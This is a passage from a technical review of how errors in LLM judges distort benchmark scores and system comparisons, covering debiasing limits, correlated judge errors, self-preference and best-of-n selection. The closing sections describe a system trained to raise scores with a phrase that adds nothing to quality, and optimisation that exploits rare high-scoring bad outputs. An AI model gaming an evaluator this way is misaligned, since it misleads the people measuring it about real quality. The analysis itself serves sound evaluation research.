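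The bound also assumes that the tests for sound problems never err. When Zheng and colleagues checked their test-writing method on 80 problems with known solutions, the tests accepted 94.5% of correct programs (the sensitivity) and rejected 86.0% of incorrect ones (the specificity). If 14% of incorrect programs always passed, no model could score below 14%, yet the weakest model on the benchmark scored 5.5%. Specificity must therefore have been at least 94.5% for that model's programs, so the 86.0% measured in the check did not carry over to them. Perhaps a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch than those in the check, which may have been near misses.

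### Why scores cannot separate taste from quality

Some analysts try to do without labels by modelling the evaluator's bias. If a judge favours long answers, they add length to the statistical model, estimate how much the judge rewards it, and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the judge's verdicts cannot support this estimate.

They consider a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a quality u. Let x be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, t the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ its preference for whichever answer comes first. When the judge sees answer A and then answer B,

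log-odds of choosing A = (u_A − u_B) + t(x_A − x_B) + κ

If we add any amount d to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract d from t, the quality difference changes by d(x_A − x_B) and the taste term changes by −d(x_A − x_B), so the log-odds stay the same for every possible pair.

Suppose a judge with no position preference chooses an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The answers may be equally good and the judge may have a taste for elaboration of 1, or the judge may have no such taste and the elaborate answer may be better by 1. More comparisons cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result for every comparison. Only apparent quality, u + tx, can be estimated from the verdicts, where u is actual quality and tx is the effect of the judge's taste. Ordinary scores have the same problem, since a judge that adds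 a point for length can produce the same scores as a fair judge reading long answers that are a point better.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts by fixing t at a series of values and refitting all the qualities each time. In all 48 sets of answers, the fit was the same to four decimal places, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference. They acknowledge that the mathematics is well established in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, but say that people who correct language model judges have overlooked it.

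### How a correction repeats its prior

Statistical software will still produce an estimate of t if the analyst supplies a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. The usual prior says that quality and taste are both probably near zero and have nothing to do with each other. The estimate of t is then roughly

covariance of apparent quality and x / variance of x

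When x is 0 or 1, this is the difference in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers. With 30 answers, half of them elaborate, and the main settings of Xu and colleagues, the model would attribute about 99% of that difference to the judge's bias. If elaborate answers really are better by 0.6 and the judge's bias adds another 0.4, the correction removes almost all of the 1.0, including the real advantage. Tuning the strength of the prior to the data changes the split between quality and bias, but the split still rests on an assumption.

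The correction works well when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers about the Moon from true and false statements, then added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to half of them, regardless of quality. Five cheaper judges clearly favored answers with these clauses. After correction, their rankings recovered a larger share of the five best answers, with gains of 20 to 32 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the share rose from 50% to 82%. Most of the stronger judges found all five without the correction. On SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, correcting for length lowered the recovery rate for top summaries from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and elaboration reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers, so there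 is no general threshold for deciding when to use it.

Position bias is an exception because the same two answers can be shown in both orders. Swapping them reverses the sign of the quality and taste terms but leaves κ unchanged, so κ is the average, across the two orders, of the log-odds of choosing the first answer. If the judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first, and B 40% of the time when B comes first, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, and κ is 0.49. This method doesn't work for length because each answer has only one length.

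One can create the comparison by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. If the two versions are equally good, their qualities cancel, and t can be estimated from the judge's choices between them once κ is known. Xu and colleagues tried this with four judges, using 40 answers in two versions each. Moving t away from its best value worsened the fit by up to 172.7 units of log-likelihood. When the model treated the versions as unrelated answers, changing t did not affect the fit. The company could do the same with its live answers, without labels, but only for features it can change without changing quality. Its rewrites must not make an answer clearer or introduce a mistake, and the judge must treat elaboration in the rewrites as it does in ordinary answers.

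Xu and colleagues also propose a check that uses a few trusted comparisons, from people or a much stronger judge. It applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten trusted comparisons, the check never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Because those trials came from only 60 sets of answers, the researchers put the upper limit on such mistakes at 6% of sets. The check was also conservative. When elaboration was irrelevant to quality, it applied the correction in only 34% of cases with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

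### What scores can say about rankings

Sometimes a company only needs to know which of several systems is best. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (first titled *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*), Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when scores without labels determine the ranking.

For pass/fail scores, the equation for the mean score implies that a higher mean score always means a higher true share, if the judge has the same error rates for every system and does better than chance. The data therefore identify the ranking of the systems even when J is unknown, but not the size of the gaps between them. Vossler and colleagues also allow a judge to have different error rates for its own answers. The ranking is still identified with at least two judges and four systems, provided each judge's error rates are the same for all the other systems.

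With three or more grades, even identical error rates are not enough. Suppose a judge grades two systems' answers from 1 to 3, and the company considers two explanations for the grades. The judge may be harsh, giving a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, or lenient, giving a 2 to half of those that deserve a 1. Under either explanation, it grades all other answers correctly.

| | Share graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | True average if judge is harsh | True average if judge is lenient |
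|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| System B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

System A is better if the judge is harsh, and System B is better if the judge is lenient. The grades fit both explanations exactly, and collecting more of them would not show which is correct. On a scale with two grades, the judge's mistakes can change the size of the differences between systems but not their ranking. On a scale with three, the ranking also depends on how far the middle grade is from the other two in true quality.

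The "simplex" in the title is, for three grades, a triangle in which each point is a possible mix of grades. The judge gives one mix of grades to work that deserves a 1, another to work that deserves a 2, and a third to work that deserves a 3. These three mixes are the corners of a smaller triangle inside the first, and each system's grades are a point in the smaller triangle. The company sees the systems' points but not the corners, and different sets of corners can imply different rankings of the systems.

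Some rankings are less fragile. Vossler and colleagues fitted a model to five benchmarks and gradually allowed the judges' error rates to differ more between systems. On three benchmarks, the correlation between the new rankings and the original stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which many systems scored alike, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The judges mostly marked MMLU-Pro answers right or wrong, so using only two grades does not keep a ranking stable when error rates vary by system. Accounting for uncertainty about the judges also made the intervals for each system's rank more reliable. On MMLU-Pro, the 95% intervals contained the true rank for all the systems, compared with 47% of them when the intervals covered only chance error.

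### Using a second evaluator instead of labels

A company without live labels might hope to check several evaluators against one another. Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diseases that have no perfect test, and one solution, the Hui-Walter design, applies two imperfect tests to two populations.

Suppose the company hides its test labels and runs a second evaluator, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, on both the test answers and the live ones. Suppose also that the first evaluator's error rates are constant, so that 60% of the test answers and 30% of the live ones are good. The company knows none of these figures. It observes the following:

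| | Test answers | Live answers |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator passes | 0.660 | 0.480 |
| Second evaluator passes | 0.520 | 0.310 |
| Both pass | 0.444 | 0.237 |

These six numbers give six equations. The shares that only one evaluator passes, or that neither passes, can be calculated from them and so add no further equations. The six unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates.

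The mean scores fell by 18 and 21 points. Each fall is that evaluator's J times the fall in quality, so their ratio is also the ratio of the two Js. The rest of the information comes from how often the evaluators agree. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.66 × 0.52 = 34.3% of the test answers, but they both pass 44.4%. When their mistakes are independent, the excess of 10.1 points comes entirely from both responding to the truth, and it equals θ(1 − θ) times the product of the two Js. Solving the equations gives base rates of 60% and 30% and all four error rates, without a single label. (A mirror-image solution swaps good and bad answers, which the company can dismiss if it believes that its evaluators do better than chance.)

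The design requires each evaluator's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both populations. Otherwise there would be ten unknowns and only six equations. The second evaluator therefore removes the need for labels, but not the need to assume constant error rates. The evaluators' mistakes must also be independent given the truth. Among bad answers, for instance, one evaluator must be no more likely to pass an answer because the other did. Finally, the base rates must differ, since two populations with the same base rate would produce the same three equations twice.

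Suppose the evaluators share a blind spot, so that 7% of bad answers pass both of them instead of the 3% that independence implies, and nothing else changes. The design would estimate that 63% of the test answers and 36% of the live ones are good, and overstate both evaluators' specificities. The company would get no warning, because the wrong solution fits all six numbers exactly. Including shared mistakes in the model would add one unknown for good answers and one for bad, making eight unknowns for six equations.

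With three evaluators, one population is enough. The seven freely varying shares of verdict patterns match the seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and one base rate. The company could then drop the test data and the assumption that error rates carry over from it, but the estimates would depend entirely on the evaluators' errors being independent given the correct verdict.

Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known model of this kind in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers. As *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains, the model treats the true label as a hidden variable and infers it with an algorithm called EM. The algorithm starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote. It estimates each evaluator's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until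 the estimates barely change. Later versions add features such as the difficulty of each item, but most still assume that the votes are independent once the model accounts for its hidden variables.

### Language models make the same mistakes

The assumption that two language models make independent errors is hard to defend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger collection of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A more accurate second evaluator could therefore make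 errors that are less independent of the first one's.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the answer key. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever that model had made the same mistake. Their main measure does not directly test the assumption behind the Hui-Walter design, because two pass/fail evaluators that are both wrong about an answer must agree. A direct test would measure how often both are wrong about the same answer.

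*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this for a panel of nine judges and finds, as its title indicates, that they were worth only about two independent votes. The best single judge outperformed the whole panel, because majority voting diluted its verdicts with weaker votes that largely repeated one another. If every pair of n judges has the same error correlation r, the usual formula for the effective number of votes is

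n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges are worth two effective votes, the formula gives a correlation r of about 0.44 between their errors. As the number of judges grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than three votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also concludes, more generally, that adding judges can add only a limited amount of independent evidence while their errors stay positively correlated.

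Asking the same model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The paper also finds that using judges from different model families does not by itself make their errors independent when they share a prompt.

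*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting does not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Neither result measures judges' error rates, but both make it less plausible that language models make mistakes independently of one another.

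One response is to model the shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a method called CARE that did this and reduced the error in combined judgements by up to 25%. However, the established methods that the paper tested did not close the gap between its panel and independent judges. Any such method must assume a form for the dependence, because each new term adds an unknown and again leaves too few equations.

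Another response is to choose evaluators that work in different ways. UniCode gets many of the correct outputs for its new problems by majority vote among programs written by language models. Those programs often share a flaw, so Zheng and colleagues first compare them with a slow program that tries every possibility on small inputs, and discard any that disagree with it. This reduced the rate of shared failures from 18.7% to 5.2%. A company might likewise pair a language model judge with program tests or a search of its own documents, though many tasks have no check of this kind.

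Comparing two pass/fail evaluators can reveal some problems even if their errors are correlated, because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 40% of live answers, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, so at least one evaluator is wrong on 20% or more. If the company trusts the second evaluator to be wrong at most 10% of the time, its own must be wrong at least 30% of the time, and the 18% cap fails. This reasoning doesn't assume independent errors or constant error rates. High agreement doesn't show that the error rates are low, since two evaluators that agree on 95% of live answers could both be right on nearly all of them or make the same mistakes. Only labels from deployment could show which.

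## Comparing two systems when the evaluator treats them differently

Without labels from deployment, the company can't determine how good its live assistant is. It may still be able to tell whether a new assistant is better than the current one, because a comparison can tolerate some errors that would ruin an estimate of either assistant's quality. Each mean score equals the true share of good answers plus the evaluator's bias on that assistant, so

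measured difference − true difference = bias on the new assistant − bias on the current one

If an evaluator has the same bias toward two systems, the bias cancels out of the difference between their scores, however large it is. On Fiedler's law questions, for example, Mistral Large overrated both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 by 39 percentage points, so the measured difference was 2.5 points and the true difference was 2.6. Fiedler attributes the match to luck, and the same judge was badly wrong about the difference between these two models in biology.

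### Equal error rates shrink the difference

Equal error rates do not make the biases equal, because bias also depends on the base rate. Instead, for any two systems with the same error rates,

measured difference = J × true difference

Schultzberg describes this as the benign case because the difference shrinks but keeps its sign as long as J is positive. The shrinkage still makes real gains harder to distinguish from chance. With J at 0.60, a comparison needs about 2.8 times as many answers as it would with a perfect evaluator.

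The evaluator's error rates on the two systems have to match each other, but they don't have to match those in the test. In the table, the original error rates come from the company's test, and the stricter evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85.

| | Current assistant | New assistant | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Passes, original error rates | 66% | 72% | +6 |
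| Passes, stricter with both assistants | 48% | 53.5% | +5.5 |
| Passes, stricter with the new assistant only | 66% | 53.5% | −12.5 |

When the evaluator becomes stricter with both assistants, each score falls by about 18 points, but the difference between them barely changes. When it becomes stricter with only one, the better assistant appears much worse.

The company can make equal error rates more plausible by running both assistants at once on random halves of its live traffic, so that they receive the same mix of questions. That doesn't help if the two assistants write differently and the evaluator reacts to the difference.

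### How a small change in sensitivity can reverse the result

Schultzberg works out what happens when the error rates differ between an old version of a system and a new one:

measured difference = J × true difference + θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)

Here J is the evaluator's value for the old version, θ is the new version's true share of good outputs, and each change is the new version's rate minus the old version's. The last two terms do not depend on the size of the true difference, so they can easily outweigh it when it is small.

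In Schultzberg's example, an evaluator has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 on the old version of a support assistant, which gives a J of 0.85. The new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but it writes in a different style, and the evaluator's sensitivity drops to 0.87 on its replies. The true gain contributes 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points to the measured difference, and the lost sensitivity subtracts 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points. A real improvement of 2.0 points therefore appears as a decline of 0.25 points. A loss of just over 2.6 points of sensitivity would have reversed the sign.

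When the evaluator's bias is large enough to reverse a comparison, more data makes the wrong result more likely. For a true gain of 1.6 points from a base of 60%, Schultzberg calculates that the same three-point loss of sensitivity would give the measured difference the wrong sign 58% of the time with 1,000 tasks per version. Chance would account for a good part of that, since the sign would be wrong about 27% of the time even with equal error rates and separate samples. With 100,000 tasks per version, the sign would almost never be wrong if the error rates were equal, but it would be wrong about 99% of the time with the three-point loss.

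If the team can only put a limit on how much the error rates differ, the result is a range. Suppose it knows that J is 0.85 for the old version and that neither error rate differs by more than three points between versions. The distortion is then at most three points either way, and a measured difference of −0.25 implies a true difference between

(−0.25 − 3) / 0.85 = −3.8 and (−0.25 + 3) / 0.85 = +3.2 points

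This identified set includes both a substantial decline and a substantial improvement, so the team can learn almost nothing from the score about which version is better. With a three-point limit, the team can be sure of the sign only if the measured difference is larger than three points, whatever the value of J.

The team could use human labels on outputs from both versions to measure the evaluator's error rates on each and remove the distortion. Detecting small differences in those rates takes many labels, though. If sensitivity is about 0.90, the team would need roughly 870 truly good outputs from each version to measure a change in it to within plus or minus three percentage points.

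### Judges that favour their own outputs

Schultzberg gives self-preference as one known cause of unequal error rates. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than they deserve, and it can extend to outputs from related models. A company that builds its new assistant on the same model it uses as a judge could therefore see an improvement that isn't real.

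A judge may often prefer its own answers because they are better, so measuring self-preference means separating it from quality. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge pairs of answers from those families, although no model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over other families' by 16 points on average, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. But the other three judges also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4% of the available support, compared with 62.0% from the Qwen judge. Yi's answers got only 42.1% from the other three judges and 49.7% from the Yi judge. Both judges therefore gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did.

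Comparing judges in this way shows that they differ, but not which is right. Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers, and accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the effect. However, these people often disagreed with one another, so they may have missed some differences in quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured judges' errors against known answers. In one experiment, judges read programs and predicted whether each would pass a set of tests, which the researchers could check by running them. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to mistake a failed test for a pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had, so its specificity was lower for its own outputs.

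That ratio exaggerates the practical problem. No error rate can exceed 100%, so GPT-5's average rate for unrelated models' programs was at most 5%, and dividing by such a small number can give a large ratio even when the effect on scores is small. Part of the gap came from difficulty, because a strong model mostly fails on tests that are hard to judge. When programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. On a set of simple formatting instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own outputs.

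The effect on scores is clearer in HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that judges mark against written criteria. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the majority vote of five models did, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The difference was nearly 11 points for Gemma 3 4B and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Pombal and colleagues had no expert verdicts for these answers, so the figures measure how far each judge departed from the other models. A panel of judges reduced self-preference on the formatting instructions but did not eliminate it.

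Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

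Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that word fragments in same-family answers were about twice as predictable to the judge as those in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

Self-preference isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores and with those of unrelated judges, and found no significant self-preference for any of three model families. All three estimates were within 0.04 standard deviations of zero.

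Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook confusion for favouritism. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, so the judge had no answer of its own to favour. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. Most of the judges were older models, so the proportions may differ for current ones.

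This finding weakens the case that judges recognize and reward their own work, but comparisons can still be biased. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), judges are especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on the questions they answer badly. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't, whoever wrote them. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it can't solve, so its specificity on its own outputs is 0.50. If half of another system's wrong answers are to questions the judge can solve, its specificity on that system is 0.70. The comparison therefore favours the judge's own outputs, even though the judge has no preference for its own writing.

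### Reusing one system's labels to correct another's score

Many teams have labels for their current system and none for a proposed replacement. If the evaluator has the same error rates on both, the team can measure those rates on the current system and use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct both scores. The specificity terms cancel when it subtracts one corrected score from the other, leaving

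corrected difference = measured difference / J

Dividing by J, which is positive, cannot change the sign of the difference. If unequal error rates have reversed the comparison, this correction leaves it reversed and makes the false difference larger. In Schultzberg's example, the difference goes from −0.25 to −0.29. With a weaker evaluator, J is smaller, so the false difference grows much more.

Fiedler first examined this in simulations where one system was truly better by five points. When J was 0.30 for one system and 0.60 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth on average than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Even when the two values of J differed by only 0.05, the correction's intervals missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and even more often at low values.

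Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. Qwen served as the current system, with labels for a random third of the questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Subject and judge | True | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
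| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the corrected result put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded a tie. This happened because Mistral Large's sensitivity was 24 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen. With the measured error rates, Schultzberg's formula predicts a difference of about −16 points, reasonably close to the −12.7 in the uncorrected scores. Self-preference doesn't explain the result, because Gemma 4 also graded the answers from Gemma 3, a model in its own family, much more harshly.

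A team that labelled some of Gemma's biology answers would have noticed the problem in advance. Fiedler recommends checking J for each system and the difference between the two values. With Mistral Large as the evaluator, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

In mathematics, the correction put Gemma clearly behind Qwen even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the same checks looked acceptable. Under Mistral Large, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.25 to +0.02, included zero. Fiedler therefore treats a near-zero difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

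J combines sensitivity and specificity, so changes in the two can offset each other. If sensitivity rises by five points on a new system and specificity falls by five, J stays the same, but the new system's score rises by five points whatever its quality. It is therefore better to compare the two rates separately. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was six points lower for Gemma (interval −9.9 to −2.1). In engineering, its specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J did not. The shared correction in engineering turned a true difference of 1.2 points into an estimated 20.8.

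Separate checks can still miss a problem. With Gemma 4 as the mathematics judge, the intervals for the differences in sensitivity, specificity and J all included zero, but the shared correction still gave a misleading result. The interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −8.7 to +0.5 points, so the difference could have been zero or large enough to decide a close comparison.

### What separate labels repair, and what they cost

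If the team labels outputs from both systems, it no longer has to assume that the evaluator's error rates are the same for both. Fiedler tested two ways of doing this. One applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to each system with its own error rates, which takes twice as many labels as the shared correction. The other applies PPI++ to each system separately. Fiedler ran PPI++ with as many labels as the shared correction, split evenly between the two systems, and also with twice that number. These totals were about 240 and 480 labels in biology, and 430 and 860 in mathematics.

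| Subject and judge | True | Separate error rates, double the labels | Separate PPI++, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

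With separate error rates, all four intervals now include the true difference, but the biology intervals are too wide to be useful. The evaluator can hardly tell Gemma's good biology answers from its bad ones, and knowing the evaluator's error rates more accurately does not change that.

PPI++ did better without extra labels, because it relies mostly on the labels when the evaluator is weak. In mathematics it came close to the true difference under both judges, and in biology it identified the better model. Doubling the number of labels narrowed its intervals by about 40% but hardly changed the estimates.

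The biology estimates were still about ten points too high, and with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval just missed the true difference. Chance may explain this, because all the biology estimates used labels from the same random third of the questions. If Gemma happened to do unusually well on those questions, every biology estimate would be too high. The misses under the two judges are therefore not independent evidence against the method.

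For a single comparison, then, reusing the current system's labels doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because splitting the same number between the two systems gives a more reliable answer. Reuse could save labels over many comparisons if the error rates were stable, but the team would first need labels from several systems to find out whether they are.

### A scorer can be accurate overall and wrong about a difference

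The two sides of a comparison can also be the same models under different instructions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then used follow-up prompts to see whether pressure made them invent facts. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. Crayton checked the scorer against labels from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and used a third, MiniMax M3, as a second rater. No person labelled the responses, so the study measures how far the scorer's results differed from other models' labels, which may be wrong.

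In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases flagged. It does not count the harmless responses the scorer correctly leaves unflagged, so it can hide large differences in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged. That rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions.

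The lowest and highest rates rest on very few cases, 1 false flag among 38 harmless responses and 7 among 21. A test of whether all six rates were equal gave a p-value of 0.105, so chance could explain the spread. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions would take about 292 harmless responses from each.

Crayton got a clearer result by checking the comparisons directly. For 300 combinations of model and question, both raters labeled the responses to four follow-up prompts, 2,400 ratings in all. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. In the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher with the expression of certainty than with the neutral prompt. In Mistral Large 3's labels, it was 2.3 points higher, with an interval of −3.2 to +7.8. The scorer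 overstated the difference by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8), and Mistral Large 3's labels gave no good evidence that the prompt had any effect.

Two other comparisons held up better. A prompt that also insisted the invented thing existed raised the rate by 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to Mistral Large 3, with an interval above zero. In the remaining comparison, the two differed by less than half a point. The scorer was therefore adequate for one comparison and misleading for another, which a single accuracy figure could not have shown.

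The choice of cases for checking the scorer also mattered. Before drawing the balanced sample, Crayton looked for failures in a separate set of 550 difficult responses, where the scorer's F1 was only 0.669. Under a prompt that appealed to authority, 63% of the scorer's flags were right in the difficult set and 97% in the balanced one. For the models' initial answers, the figures were 68% and 79%. The scorer therefore looked slightly less reliable under the authority prompt than on initial answers in the difficult set, but considerably more reliable in the balanced set, although the intervals were wide. Difficult cases help show how a scorer fails, but they can give the wrong impression of which side of a comparison its errors favour.

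Crayton also tried correcting the 11.3-point difference with separate error rates for each prompt, measured on 48 responses per condition in the balanced sample. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Comparing the rater's labels directly on the 300 matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The direct comparison was much more precise and did not depend on error rates from one sample applying to another, but it made no use of the automatic scores.

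## What in deployment changes an evaluator's errors

Whether each of the three stability assumptions holds in deployment depends on what has changed since the test. Choosing outputs by their scores is the simplest change to analyse, because it can create a large bias even when the system, the questions and the evaluator stay the same.

### Choosing outputs by their scores

Many systems generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. An evaluator with no average bias will still overrate the winners, because an output can win by being good or by being scored too high.

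Suppose the truth Y and the error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score S is their sum. The evaluator's average bias on ordinary outputs is then zero. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, and S has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Truth and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The highest-scoring output therefore has an expected truth of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25.

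| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average truth | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | +0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | +1.77 |

Selection improves the outputs, but assuming constant bias would put the quality of the best of 16 at 2.50, twice the true figure. Assuming constant error rates would also give 2.50, because in the test an output's score equalled its true quality on average. Among winners, the score is higher than the true quality on average. Assuming constant score meaning gives the correct figure. Selection uses only the scores, so outputs that score 2.50 have an average true quality of 1.25 whether or not they won.

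The company still needs enough labelled outputs that score as high as the winners. Nearly half of best-of-16 winners score above 2.50, compared with about 4% of ordinary outputs, so a test with 1,000 labelled ordinary outputs would contain only about 39 that score this high.

A map from score to truth can also fail if it pools different kinds of question. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, 95% of passes on easy questions were good but only 43% of passes on hard ones. Hard questions made up 40% of the test but produced only a quarter of the passes. Suppose the company now generates 16 answers to each question and sends the customer one that passes. Almost every question yields a pass, so hard questions account for 40% of the passes that customers receive. The pooled map implies that 82% of those answers are good, when the true share is 74%. Separate maps for easy and hard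 questions give 74%. (Constant bias gives 94%, and constant error rates give an impossible 117%.)

Selecting the best-scored output from more candidates can eventually make results worse if the evaluator gives its highest scores to something rare and bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third appears 2% of the time, with an acceptability of 0.4 and the highest score. A single random output has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the best-scored of four raises it to 0.84, but choosing from 16 gives 0.76 and choosing from 100 gives 0.47, because the bad output is then usually among the candidates. In a similar calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 and then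 falls towards 0.10 as the number of candidates increases to 4,096.

These examples are invented. Each score keeps its meaning in them, but a company that labelled 100 ordinary outputs from the first example would see the bad one only about twice. The distribution of the errors also matters. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kwa et al. of "catastrophic" cases in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In these cases, the highest scores can consist almost entirely of error.

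### Training against the score

Best-of-n chooses among outputs that the system would have produced anyway, so a given score keeps the same meaning. Training a system to get higher scores changes the outputs themselves, so this is no longer guaranteed.

In the example with normal distributions, suppose training teaches the system a phrase that adds 1 to every score and nothing to quality. The average score rises to 1 while the average truth stays at 0. Outputs with score s used to have an average truth of s/2, and now have (s − 1)/2. The old map therefore gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average truth, and the other two assumptions each give 1. All three estimates show an improvement, although quality has not changed.

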